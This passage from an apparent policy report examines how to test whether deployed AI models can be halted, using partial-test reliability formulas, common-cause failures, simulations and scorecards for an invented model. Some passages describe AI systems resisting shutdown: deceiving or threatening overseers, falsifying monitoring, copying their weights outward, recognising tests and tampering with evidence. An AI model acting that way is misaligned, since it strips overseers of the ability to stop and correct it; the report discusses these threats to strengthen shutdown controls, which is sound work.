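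By December, operators have tried every regional control on Harrow, but January's result is 11 months old and the developer may have replaced the model twice. Each result therefore needs a date, and a region whose control has changed since its test should no longer count toward tested coverage. Even twelve successes in a row allow a failure rate of up to 22%, by the formula used earlier for 300 unanswered requests.

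Planned retirements come last because they remove a model permanently, but using one as a trial adds no disruption, since the developer was going to withdraw the model anyway. A developer can also run a trial when it withdraws a model from only one group of customers. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported on 7 July that Anthropic would remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions at midnight Pacific time and keep it for customers who paid by use. This kind of cut-off has an exact start time and a definite group of users, so a company can count how many of them still get answers at 12:05 a.m. and track where the others go.

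| Test | Coverage | Time to halt | Share stopped | Critical services | Safe restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Finds missing surfaces | No | No | Finds missing fallbacks | Finds missing steps |
| Discussion exercise | Finds disputed surfaces | Deciding only | No | Finds plans that clash | Finds disputes over who decides |
| Order acknowledged, not executed | Checks contacts, not controls | Delivery and authentication | No | Only whether warnings arrive | No |
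| Isolated copy | Shows that a control can work | Execution, probably too short | On the copy only | No | Technical work |
| One region or group | Yes, for that part | Yes, for that part | Yes, for that part | Yes, for a short stop | Return of that part |
| Rotating stops | Yes, one part at a time | Yes, one part at a time | Yes, one part at a time | Yes, one part at a time | Repeated small returns |
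| Planned retirement | Finds forgotten surfaces | Execution, with long notice | Yes, including stragglers | Only with time to prepare | No, the model doesn't return |

A retirement is the only test in the table that can close every surface of a model on one day. But customers have had time to prepare, and the developer usually has a newer model ready for them, so a retirement is a poor guide to a sudden halt that also removes the replacement.

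### The emergency valve that moves partway

Oil and gas plants have a similar problem with emergency shutdown valves. A valve may stay open for years and then have to close quickly. Closing it fully to test it would stop production, so engineers turn it a little way and back while the plant keeps running, which is called a partial stroke test. In the tests described in *Partial Stroke Tests*, a trade article in Process Industry Informer, they turned the valve at least 15 degrees. A partial stroke test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely and seal.

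*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) gives several reasons why engineers settle for partial tests. Full tests cost more, take longer and often interrupt production, and some devices can't survive one. Tests under real conditions may also create more danger than they prevent, as when checking a gas detector would mean filling a plant with poisonous gas.

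Engineers summarise the effect of testing as the average chance of failure on demand, which is the probability that a safety device is broken when somebody needs it. Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and a test every T years finds and fixes them. A fault can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or T/2. The device is therefore broken for about λ × T/2 of the time. A partial test can find only some of the faults, so the others need a separate term:

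Average chance of failure = c × λ × T₁/2 + (1 − c) × λ × T₂/2

Here c is the share of faults that a partial test can detect, T₁ is the time between partial tests, and T₂ is the time between full tests. The formula is an approximation that works best when faults occur much less often than tests.

We can apply this to Harrow's halt control, again with invented numbers. Suppose the control develops one serious fault every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 per year. Quarterly partial tests can detect 70% of faults, and only a full test, run every four years, finds the rest.

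0.7 × 0.1 × 0.25/2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.00875 + 0.06 = 0.069

The control has about a 6.9% chance of failing when officials need it. Six of those percentage points come from the 30% of faults that the partial tests miss. The next table shows what would happen if the operators changed the tests.

| Testing plan | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Full test every four years, no partial tests | About 20% |
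| Add quarterly partial tests | 6.9% |
| Make the partial tests weekly | 6.1% |
| Keep them quarterly, but detect 90% of faults | 3.1% |
| Keep them quarterly at 70%, with a full test every year | 2.4% |

Adding partial tests can help a great deal, but running them more often soon adds little. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows this for an illustrative valve. Partial tests every three months cut its chance of failure from 3.2% to 1.5%, but even hourly tests couldn't get it below 1.4%. Similarly, a company that advertises a thousand successful drills a year may have just repeated the same easy one.

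The result depends heavily on the 70%, which is a guess here. Process Industry Informer reports that valve tests typically find 40% to 90% of hidden faults, and that 90% is hard to achieve. Brissaud and colleagues show how to estimate the share from records, using the example of oxygen sensors in a fire-prevention system that had three partial tests and one full test a year. The partial tests found 16 failures and the full tests found another 35. After adjusting for the three months between the last partial test and the full one, Brissaud and colleagues estimated that a partial test could detect 42% of failures. If the same were true of Harrow's control, its chance of failure would be about 12%, not 6.9%.

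Estimating c requires some full tests to reveal what the partial tests missed. AI companies have no full tests of a society-wide halt, so any figure they give for c is a judgement. Accidents and real halts can help a little. After each one, engineers could list every fault that affected the halt and mark those that an earlier drill could have found.

The timing of partial tests also matters. The same system works as long as any two of its six sensors do, and quarterly partial tests cut its chance of failure from 1.03% to 0.21%. Moving those tests from months 3, 6 and 9 to about months 5, 8 and 10 cut the chance of failure by another tenth without adding any tests. Faults that only the full test can find build up during the year and leave fewer spare sensors, so repairing the remaining sensors quickly becomes more important. An AI company with several backup controls could likewise hold more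 of its drills late in the period between full tests.

For AI, though, 6.9% is probably a best case, because the formula assumes that the control had no faults at the start. Harrow's control might have had a fault since it was written, and every software update could add another. Hidden faults also accumulate if nobody ever runs a full test. At a rate of 0.03 a year, the chance that at least one is present reaches 11% after four years and 26% after ten. HSE advises that real demands on a device should be much rarer than full tests, so that a test reveals a fault before an emergency does. Without full tests, a hidden fault would come to light only in an emergency.

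The formula also doesn't account for whether people will use the control. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell and his clothes caught in an escalator. For more than 20 minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A test of the button would probably have shown that it worked, but not that riders would fail to press it.

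### Why the results can't simply be multiplied

Testing surfaces separately can't show whether they tend to fail together, which affects the chance that all of them would stop in a real halt. Suppose each of Harrow's five surfaces stops on time in 95% of its own tests. The chance that all five stop on time in a real halt is about 77% (0.95 to the fifth power) if their failures are unrelated, 75% if they always fail on different occasions, and 95% if they always fail together.

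The partial tests can't even establish that 75% is the minimum. All five operators might log in through the same identity service, which might have been working on every test day. If it goes down during the real halt, nobody can log in to stop Harrow. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate controls together. A single channel for sending orders could also cause one, as could a single team of specialists who look after the controls at several companies.

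Reliability engineers often use the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates it from about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. The paper proposes 12% for shutdown valves, where an industry handbook had used 5%. Its values are more than double the handbook's for all seven kinds of equipment it lists, which suggests that earlier reliability calculations were too optimistic.

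The rates varied a lot between installations, and there is no reason to think that 12% is right for AI, but the figure is useful for showing how a shared cause changes the calculation. In the table below, each of Harrow's surfaces still fails 5% of the time, but in the right-hand column, 12% of those failures affect all the surfaces at once.

| Outcome | Unrelated failures | 12% of failures shared |
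|---|---|---|
| All five surfaces stop | 77% | 79% |
| All five surfaces fail | About 1 in 3 million | About 1 in 170 |
| Two controls on one surface both fail, each failing 5% of the time | 1 in 400 | About 1 in 125 |

The chance of complete success rises slightly, but complete failure goes from practically impossible to likely enough that a government should plan for it. A second control on the same surface also adds much less protection than the simple calculation implies.

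On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command caused a common-cause failure at Facebook by disconnecting all its data centres from one another and from the internet. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) explains that losing the network also made the company's internet addresses unreachable, which broke many of the tools its engineers normally used to investigate outages. Their main and backup routes into the network were also down, so they had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them further. Engineers could have tested each of these systems separately and found nothing wrong.

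An AI system working against its controllers could cause several failures on purpose. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six increasingly drastic responses to an escaped AI, from monitoring it to cutting off grid electricity. They argue that a capable system could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, interfere with the computers that carry the order, and falsify the monitoring so that nobody notices. These failures would happen together because the system had arranged them, so their rate can't be estimated from oil platform maintenance records.

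Their report also shows why planners shouldn't treat a power cut as an independent last resort. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Both events would have passed as successful shutdowns in a test that ended once the grid breaker was open.

Operators can look for shared causes of failure before a halt. They list the login system, order channel, staff, network and power supply that each surface depends on, then run a drill with anything that appears more than once disabled. For example, the examiners could block the login system that Harrow's five operators share and send all five an order to acknowledge. If only two can reach their controls, the other three need another way to reach theirs.

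### What appears only when everything stops

When one region of Harrow closes for 20 minutes, most of its users can reach Harrow through another region, so the test gives little indication of how many would switch to Tiller, the invented rival, if Harrow stopped everywhere. The test also puts very little strain on Tiller. Suppose Tiller's hosts can handle 50 million requests an hour and normally receive 30 million. Each regional stop displaces about 8 million requests an hour, and Tiller could handle all of them. In the full halt considered earlier, when a quarter of Harrow's users switch, Tiller would face 55 million requests an hour, so it could fail even if all 12 monthly tests had gone perfectly.

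If the order covers Tiller too, users will turn to weaker models, telephone lines and staff. These may also be able to handle one region's users but not everyone's.

Experts can run short in the same way. Suppose 12 hospitals rely on the same three engineers to set up their fallbacks, and each setup takes one engineer two hours. In a rotating test, every hospital is ready in two hours. In a simultaneous halt, the engineers can prepare only three hospitals at a time, so the last three are not ready for eight hours. If the hospitals can tolerate four hours without Harrow, six of the 12 will exceed the limit, although all 12 passed their own tests.

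The restart brings another surge. During the 2021 outage, power use at individual Facebook data centres fell by tens of megawatts. Engineers worried that restoring everything at once could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes, so they increased the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. According to Facebook, that experience helped its services return fairly quickly without further widespread failures.

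But the company had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The drills had prepared the engineers for the restart, which resembled something they had practised, but apparently hadn't shown how many repair tools would stop working without the network. This is probably the best real example of how useful partial tests are. AI operators should expect their own partial tests to prepare them well for the parts they rehearse and to miss some problems elsewhere.

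### The argument over a live halt

A live halt would show these effects directly. A cautious version would stop one model everywhere it is used, for ten minutes at a quiet hour, with fallback staff already at their desks. Ten minutes is half the time the hypothetical ambulance dispatch centre can manage without help.

Supporters of live halts can point to the valve formula. If a live halt counts as a full test, holding one every year would cut the chance that Harrow's control fails from 6.9% to 2.4%. It would also show whether all the operators obey an order that costs them money. AI services already go down by accident for hours at a time, so a planned ten-minute halt would probably do less harm than one of those outages.

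Opponents can reply that a limited halt may not stay limited. The command that disconnected Facebook was supposed to assess available network capacity, and a bug kept the company's tool for blocking dangerous commands from stopping it. Similarly, a mistake in a ten-minute halt could keep Harrow off for a day. The test would also show attackers which surfaces stop last. And since the staff would be prepared, it would reveal little about a surprise halt, and nothing about whether exhausted people can keep going for nine days.

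As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that Harrow must be stopped to save 10,000 people. Reducing the chance that the control fails by 4.5 percentage points then saves 0.01 × 0.045 × 10,000, or 4.5 lives a year on average. Counting only deaths, the live halt is worthwhile if its expected death toll is lower than that. If the chance of an emergency is 0.1%, the limit falls to 0.45. Both limits are on the high side, because the calculation treats a ten-minute halt as revealing everything a full test would. People who think an emergency is likely and trust that the halt will really last only ten minutes should therefore want the test, while those who doubt either should be much more reluctant.

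A ten-minute halt of one model seems justified once its operators have passed a year of rotating stops and practised cancelling the halt. Stopping every advanced model at once is much harder to justify, because it would remove the fallbacks that make the smaller test fairly safe. If the restart went wrong, all customers would lose service at the same time.

### How simulation can narrow the gap

A computer simulation can model what happens when everything stops at once, including how users, hosts and repair staff respond, without hurting anyone. Partial tests supply many of its numbers, such as how quickly each surface stops, how much traffic Tiller can handle and how long each hospital needs an engineer.

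The grid restoration standard described earlier allows simulation in place of a test. The text published by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, calls for a combination of steady-state and dynamic simulations. A steady-state simulation checks whether the network can carry its load once conditions settle, and a dynamic simulation tracks the network as conditions change. FERC and NERC (2016), the American energy regulator and the grid reliability body, examined both kinds of simulation when they reviewed the plans of nine grid organisations.

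An AI simulation would need both kinds too. Suppose Tiller's hosts bought enough machines to handle 55 million requests an hour. A steady-state model would show that the machines could handle Harrow's users, but they might still crash in the first minute, when thousands of programs stop getting responses from Harrow and all resend their requests. The simulation should also include connected systems that don't use AI. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) advises assessing how failures could spread between AI systems and the other systems around them.

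The main weakness of a simulation is that some of its most important numbers are guesses. If a tenth of Harrow's users switch to Tiller, Tiller's load reaches 40 million requests an hour, and if half of them switch, it reaches 80 million. Tiller can handle 50 million, so it would keep running in the first case and collapse in the second. Researchers should therefore publish a range of outcomes and state which assumption affects the results most.

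To validate a simulation, modelers can test its predictions of events that haven't happened yet. They could build it from the regional stops between January and June, freeze it, and record its predictions for July to December. If they give 90% ranges, about nine in ten results should fall inside them. Changing the simulation after a wrong prediction may improve it, but that prediction still counts as a miss.

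Later tests should be harder. Suppose stopping AI in either of two regions alone delays the fallback at one hospital. Adding these results predicts two delays if both regions stop together, but the real test produces five because the hospitals compete for the same engineers. A simulation that predicted five has captured an effect that the separate tests couldn't show. Researchers could then test its predictions against a planned retirement of an AI system and the next accidental outage that hits several AI companies at once.

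Accurate predictions of small stops are weak evidence that a simulation can predict a complete one. If Tiller has room for 50 million extra requests an hour and a quarter of Harrow's displaced users switch to it, Tiller doesn't overload until the tenth of Harrow's 12 regions closes. A simulation with the wrong limit for Tiller could therefore predict nine regional closures correctly and still be wrong about the complete stop. Tiller's hosts can check that limit without closing any regions, by sending artificial traffic to a spare set of machines until they fail. Creating artificial users who panic, phone the same three engineers and change their minds is much harder. The ten-minute live halt would be the best available check on those reactions, provided the authors file their predictions first.

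## Setting pass marks and detecting false assurance

Whether halting a model in 95 minutes is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time. The pass mark should therefore be based on the danger being tested for, and it will vary widely from one danger to another.

### How the danger sets the pass mark

A halt has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

T(s) ≤ L − m

Here T(s) is the time from the first warning until a share s of the target has stopped, L is the time from the same warning until nobody can undo the harm, and m is a safety margin. On the earlier stop-time curve, the shutdown of Harrow, the invented model, reaches 90% after 95 minutes and 99% after 410 minutes, when the last surface closes. The table compares those times with L for four invented dangers, with m set to zero.

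| Danger | Harm becomes irreversible after | Share that must stop | Harrow's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tricking people into sending money | 24 hours | 90% | 95 minutes | Pass |
| Agents flooding a hospital's network with traffic | 3 hours | 90% | 95 minutes | Pass |
| Agents breaking into a water company | 3 hours | All | 410 minutes | Fail |
| Harrow copying itself to outside machines | 15 minutes | All | 410 minutes | Fail |

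The fraud is slow because banks have a day to recall a payment, and stopping 90% of the agents prevents about 90% of further thefts. Both cyberattacks have a three-hour deadline. The flood needs thousands of agents at once, so losing 90% of them probably ends it, and Harrow passes with 85 minutes to spare. A single agent can open the water company's valves, so every agent has to stop, and Harrow is 230 minutes too late. The three-hour deadline is realistic because in July, OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored credentials within two hours and 40 minutes of the first alert.

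The last row assumes that Harrow's weights take up 1.1 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 15 minutes. Officials need 50 minutes to decide on a halt and deliver the order, so Harrow would fail even if every operator obeyed instantly. If one copy got out after 15 minutes, found enough hardware and doubled every hour, there would be about 96 copies, none of them in the inventory, by the time the customers' servers stopped.

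Slowing the harm is sometimes easier than speeding up the halt. Limiting outgoing connections to one gigabit a second would stretch the 15 minutes to 147, which is long enough to close everything except the customers' servers. For other irreversible actions, Perez proposes a legally required delay between an agent's instruction and its final effect, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. He would require this only where the potential harm justifies the wait.

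A pass mark must also state how often the halt has to meet it. In the 20 invented drills at cloud B, two slow nights would have delayed the 90% point to 350 minutes, so Harrow meets a three-hour deadline on only 90% of nights and would fail if officials required 95%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one drill in 20 runs late, cloud B would need 59 on-time drills in a row, by the formula used earlier for unanswered requests.

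Stix and colleagues offer a way to decide which dangers need the strictest pass marks. They grade loss of control over AI systems by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. A regulator could allow a small margin for deviation and demand a large one for bounded loss of control. For strict loss of control, the pass mark has to apply to whatever comes before it, because by definition a later halt could not restore control.

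Existing legal deadlines are far too slow to use as pass marks for a shutdown. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, and Perez finds no requirement in it to confirm that a system has stopped running. California law comes closer to setting a deadline for stopping a system. It gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

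### One score or several minimums

A minister would probably like a single number. Harrow's developer could produce one by averaging five percentages: 92 for coverage, 90 for drills that met the three-hour deadline, 100 for test requests that got no answer, 45 for critical services that met their tolerance, and 33 for the restart, because the ambulance dispatchers can last only three of the nine days it takes. The average is 72, which sounds respectable. Raising the first two figures to 100 would increase the average to 76 without helping the dispatchers last any longer.

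*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) works out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis without using averages. It starts with nearly 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers looked for scenarios across the eight possible combinations and chose them for variety rather than likelihood. Planners who pick whichever scenarios are on their minds can end up with a lopsided list, as happened in the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

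The researchers then rate each government capability, such as cutting off a deployed model, against each scenario. They first ask three yes-or-no questions, called gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could put it together in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A capability goes on the priority list only if it meets every condition of the chosen rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, it must be needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful, so great effectiveness can't make up for severe harm.

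The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team rated each one itself, at most twice. Loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so one gap could defeat the whole response. The four capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios bear directly on halts, because all four are forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure. The researchers are not strongly confident in these results, and where no government has ever acted, the ratings are informed guesses.

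The reasoning applies to a halt even if the pilot's numbers are wrong. Harrow's surfaces, operators and fallbacks all have to work on the same night, so each measure needs its own minimum.

Minimums have a drawback that averages don't. If the mark for tested coverage is 90%, a developer at 40% gets no credit for reaching 60%, and one at 91% has no reason to keep improving. Mengesha and colleagues also accept that a government can use their gates to order its priorities but not to divide its budget. Publishing the actual values next to the minimums solves most of this, because customers and insurers can see who is improving. An average could still help to rank companies that have passed every minimum.

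### A scorecard for Harrow

Readers also need to know how good the evidence for each result is, so it gets one of five grades. A result is asserted if the operator only states it, documented if written records describe how the control should work, and exercised if the operator has tried the control and kept the results. It is witnessed if an outsider watched the test, and witnessed without notice if the outsider also chose when to run it and the staff didn't know in advance. Because the grade describes only the evidence, a bad result can have the top grade.

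Here is Harrow's scorecard for a cyberattack like the flood, with a three-hour deadline. All the entries, including the dates in 2026, are invented.

| Measure | Result | Minimum | Date | Method | Main uncertainty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92%, of which 85% tested | 90% tested | 5 October | Two separate inventories and a trial of each control | About four deployments missing, plus any hidden copies | Exercised for 85%, asserted for 7% |
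| Time to halt 90% of use, from the warning | 95 minutes | 180 minutes, on 19 nights in 20 | June to October | 20 drills | 350 minutes on two nights | Exercised |
| Share stopped | None of 300 requests answered | Under 1% answered | 9 November | Outside requests during a stop in one region | Other regions, internal use and customers' servers not sampled | Witnessed without notice |
| Critical services | 9 of 20 within tolerance, or 6 if every advanced model stops | All 20 | September | Fallbacks under real load | Services tested one at a time | Witnessed |
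| Safe restart | 9 days | 3 days, with an independent check | August | Planted fault on an isolated copy | Probably too short, because investigators expected a fault | Exercised |

Harrow passes one of the five measures. That pass is supported by the strongest evidence in the table, but it covers only one of the 12 regions.

The three-day minimum for the restart is based on how long the dispatchers can work from cards. Giving them more staff would relax that minimum, and is safer than pressing the engineers to skip checks.

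### When a result expires

A date on a scorecard is useful only if somebody has decided when the result expires. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing their scenarios and ratings at signposts agreed in advance. They cite the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, which continued to shape the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

For a halt, most signposts are changes that the developer or its customers make themselves.

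| Change | Results that expire |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or new tools for its agents | Agents' obedience to a stop request, safe restart, and any fallback that uses the same model family |
| A new reseller, or a contract with a different stop clause | Coverage, and time to halt on that surface |
| A new login system, order channel or data centre | Time to halt and share stopped on every surface that uses it |
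| A large shift in traffic between surfaces | Coverage, time to halt, and the load that fallbacks must carry |
| A hospital's new software supplier or smaller night shift | That hospital's continuity result |

Results should also expire after a fixed period, because some changes, such as an engineer leaving or a certificate lapsing, go unnoticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of 12 developers to schedule its tests for dangerous capabilities both by the calendar and by growth in computing power.

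Testing too often can make tests less thorough, though. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company moved its full capability assessments from every three months to every six in 2024 because the shorter interval pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Halt drills could have the same problem. It seems reasonable to start by treating each result as valid for at most a year and immediately retesting whatever a change affects.

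### How good scores can mislead

Most false assurance arises without lying, when an operator who wants a good result makes a series of small, defensible choices. Each choice leaves a trace that an examiner can look for.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the score | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The order names too few models | Share stopped looks high | Use of older versions or fine-tuned copies jumps when the target stops |
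| The inventory omits resellers | Coverage looks high | Total billed use is larger than the inventory's total |
| Staff are waiting for an announced drill | Time to halt looks short | Surprise drills take much longer, or the right engineer is always on duty |
| The operator counts commands sent | Share stopped looks high and early | Output from the model's servers doesn't fall when the log records a stop |
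| The operator drops failed runs | Success rate looks high | Drill numbers have gaps |
| The model recognises the test | Agents look obedient | Agents disobey more often when the test looks like ordinary work |

Dropping failed drills can greatly inflate the success rate. Suppose cloud B runs 26 drills, discards six for "technical problems" and reports 19 successes out of 20, or 95%. If the six were failures, the true rate is 73%. The operator should register each drill with an outsider before it begins, then report every registered drill and the reason for any exclusion.

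The last row is the hardest to deal with. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. To check for this, an examiner can run the same stop request in an obvious test and in a disguised one. If agents disobey 0.5% of the time in the obvious test and 4% in the disguised one, the lower figure is not a reliable estimate of how often they would disobey in a real shutdown. Equal rates are only weak evidence that the results are reliable, because the agents may have recognized both as tests.

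The policy also covers a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and may be able to hide or distort evidence. Anthropic would demand very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether AI has tampered with it. Perez objects that a high standard is a poor response to a system that can obscure the evidence. He is right if the evidence consists of reports and logs that the system can edit. But it would be much harder for the system to falsify readings from a power meter it can't reach, or to deceive an inspector who watches a technician pull a cable, so in this respect a halt is easier to check than the system's intentions.

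### What to publish, and what a witness must control

A detailed scorecard would help an attacker. Harrow's shows that customers' servers stop last, and the drill records behind it would show that cloud B is slow when one engineer is asleep. Mengesha and colleagues' method exposes gaps in government, but they think the benefits of publishing outweigh the danger. Their scenarios come from public sources and describe government functions, not methods of attack, and they think an adversary could work out the gaps anyway.

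That argument is convincing for broad results but not for the engineer's sleeping hours, which an outsider probably couldn't guess. A company could publish the values, minimums, dates, grades and number of failed drills immediately, and hold back names, network details and the exact cause of a failure until it has fixed the problem. The delay needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, or the company could keep an embarrassing weakness secret by never fixing it.

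Secrecy is currently the usual choice. According to Perez, California and New York exempt companies' reports of AI safety incidents from their public records laws, and EU law doesn't provide for publication either. Anthropic's rules for its own risk reports are better. The company says it will acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. Outside experts who review a report see almost all of it and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic has to hold such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, or when the company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for one.

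An outside witness needs access to more than the test itself. Bureau of AI points out that a reviewer who sees only what the lab selects is external but not independent. For Harrow, the witness needs the full inventory, the register of drills, and minute-by-minute counts directly from the servers. The witness also has to choose the night, the region and the test requests, since an operator would naturally pick a quiet night. The operator should be able to refuse a particular night to protect patients, but the scorecard should record each refusal, because six in a row would itself be a finding.

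The witness must also be free to publish unfavorable results. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's policy now bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. The company still selects them, with the trust's approval.

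Perez describes a stronger arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. The arrangement depends on contracts, so a company could presumably let it lapse, and the evaluators would need explicit permission to call a surprise halt drill.

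### Withdrawing a model under developers' own safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These frameworks contain very little about pass marks, or even about procedures for withdrawing a model from its users.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether each had a clear policy to stop if safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the best score on that criterion, 50%, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. xAI's commitment was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were serious and unjustifiable. xAI also had the lowest score for the safeguards themselves, 5%, which is another reason to distrust averages.

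The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 said that if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards on a model in time, even temporary ones, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It also promised exercises for emergencies, including ones in which Anthropic would have to restrict access to a model already in use. The current text contains neither commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, dates the rewrite to February 2026 and notes that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider pausing" in most circumstances, and promises firm delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It explains that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less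 safe. That is a serious argument about whether to stop, but it doesn't justify dropping the exercises.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on safeguards for future models. Perez notes that OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, until the company has specified suitable safeguards, but makes no similar commitment for models already in use. He finds nothing about such models in Google DeepMind's framework either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The new version could cover models already in use.

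Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, an older and more general document, comes closest to providing a measurement. Under the standard, as Perez describes it, developers must write down how they would roll a system back or turn its features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. This gives a documented time to halt, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test that figure, and it assumes that the means of turning the system off already exist.

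A company with a thin framework may still be able to withdraw a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its users within hours in June, four months after dropping the promise to rehearse. Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Omitting a time limit for withdrawal matters more for enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but withdrawing a model slowly violates the framework only if the framework sets a time limit.
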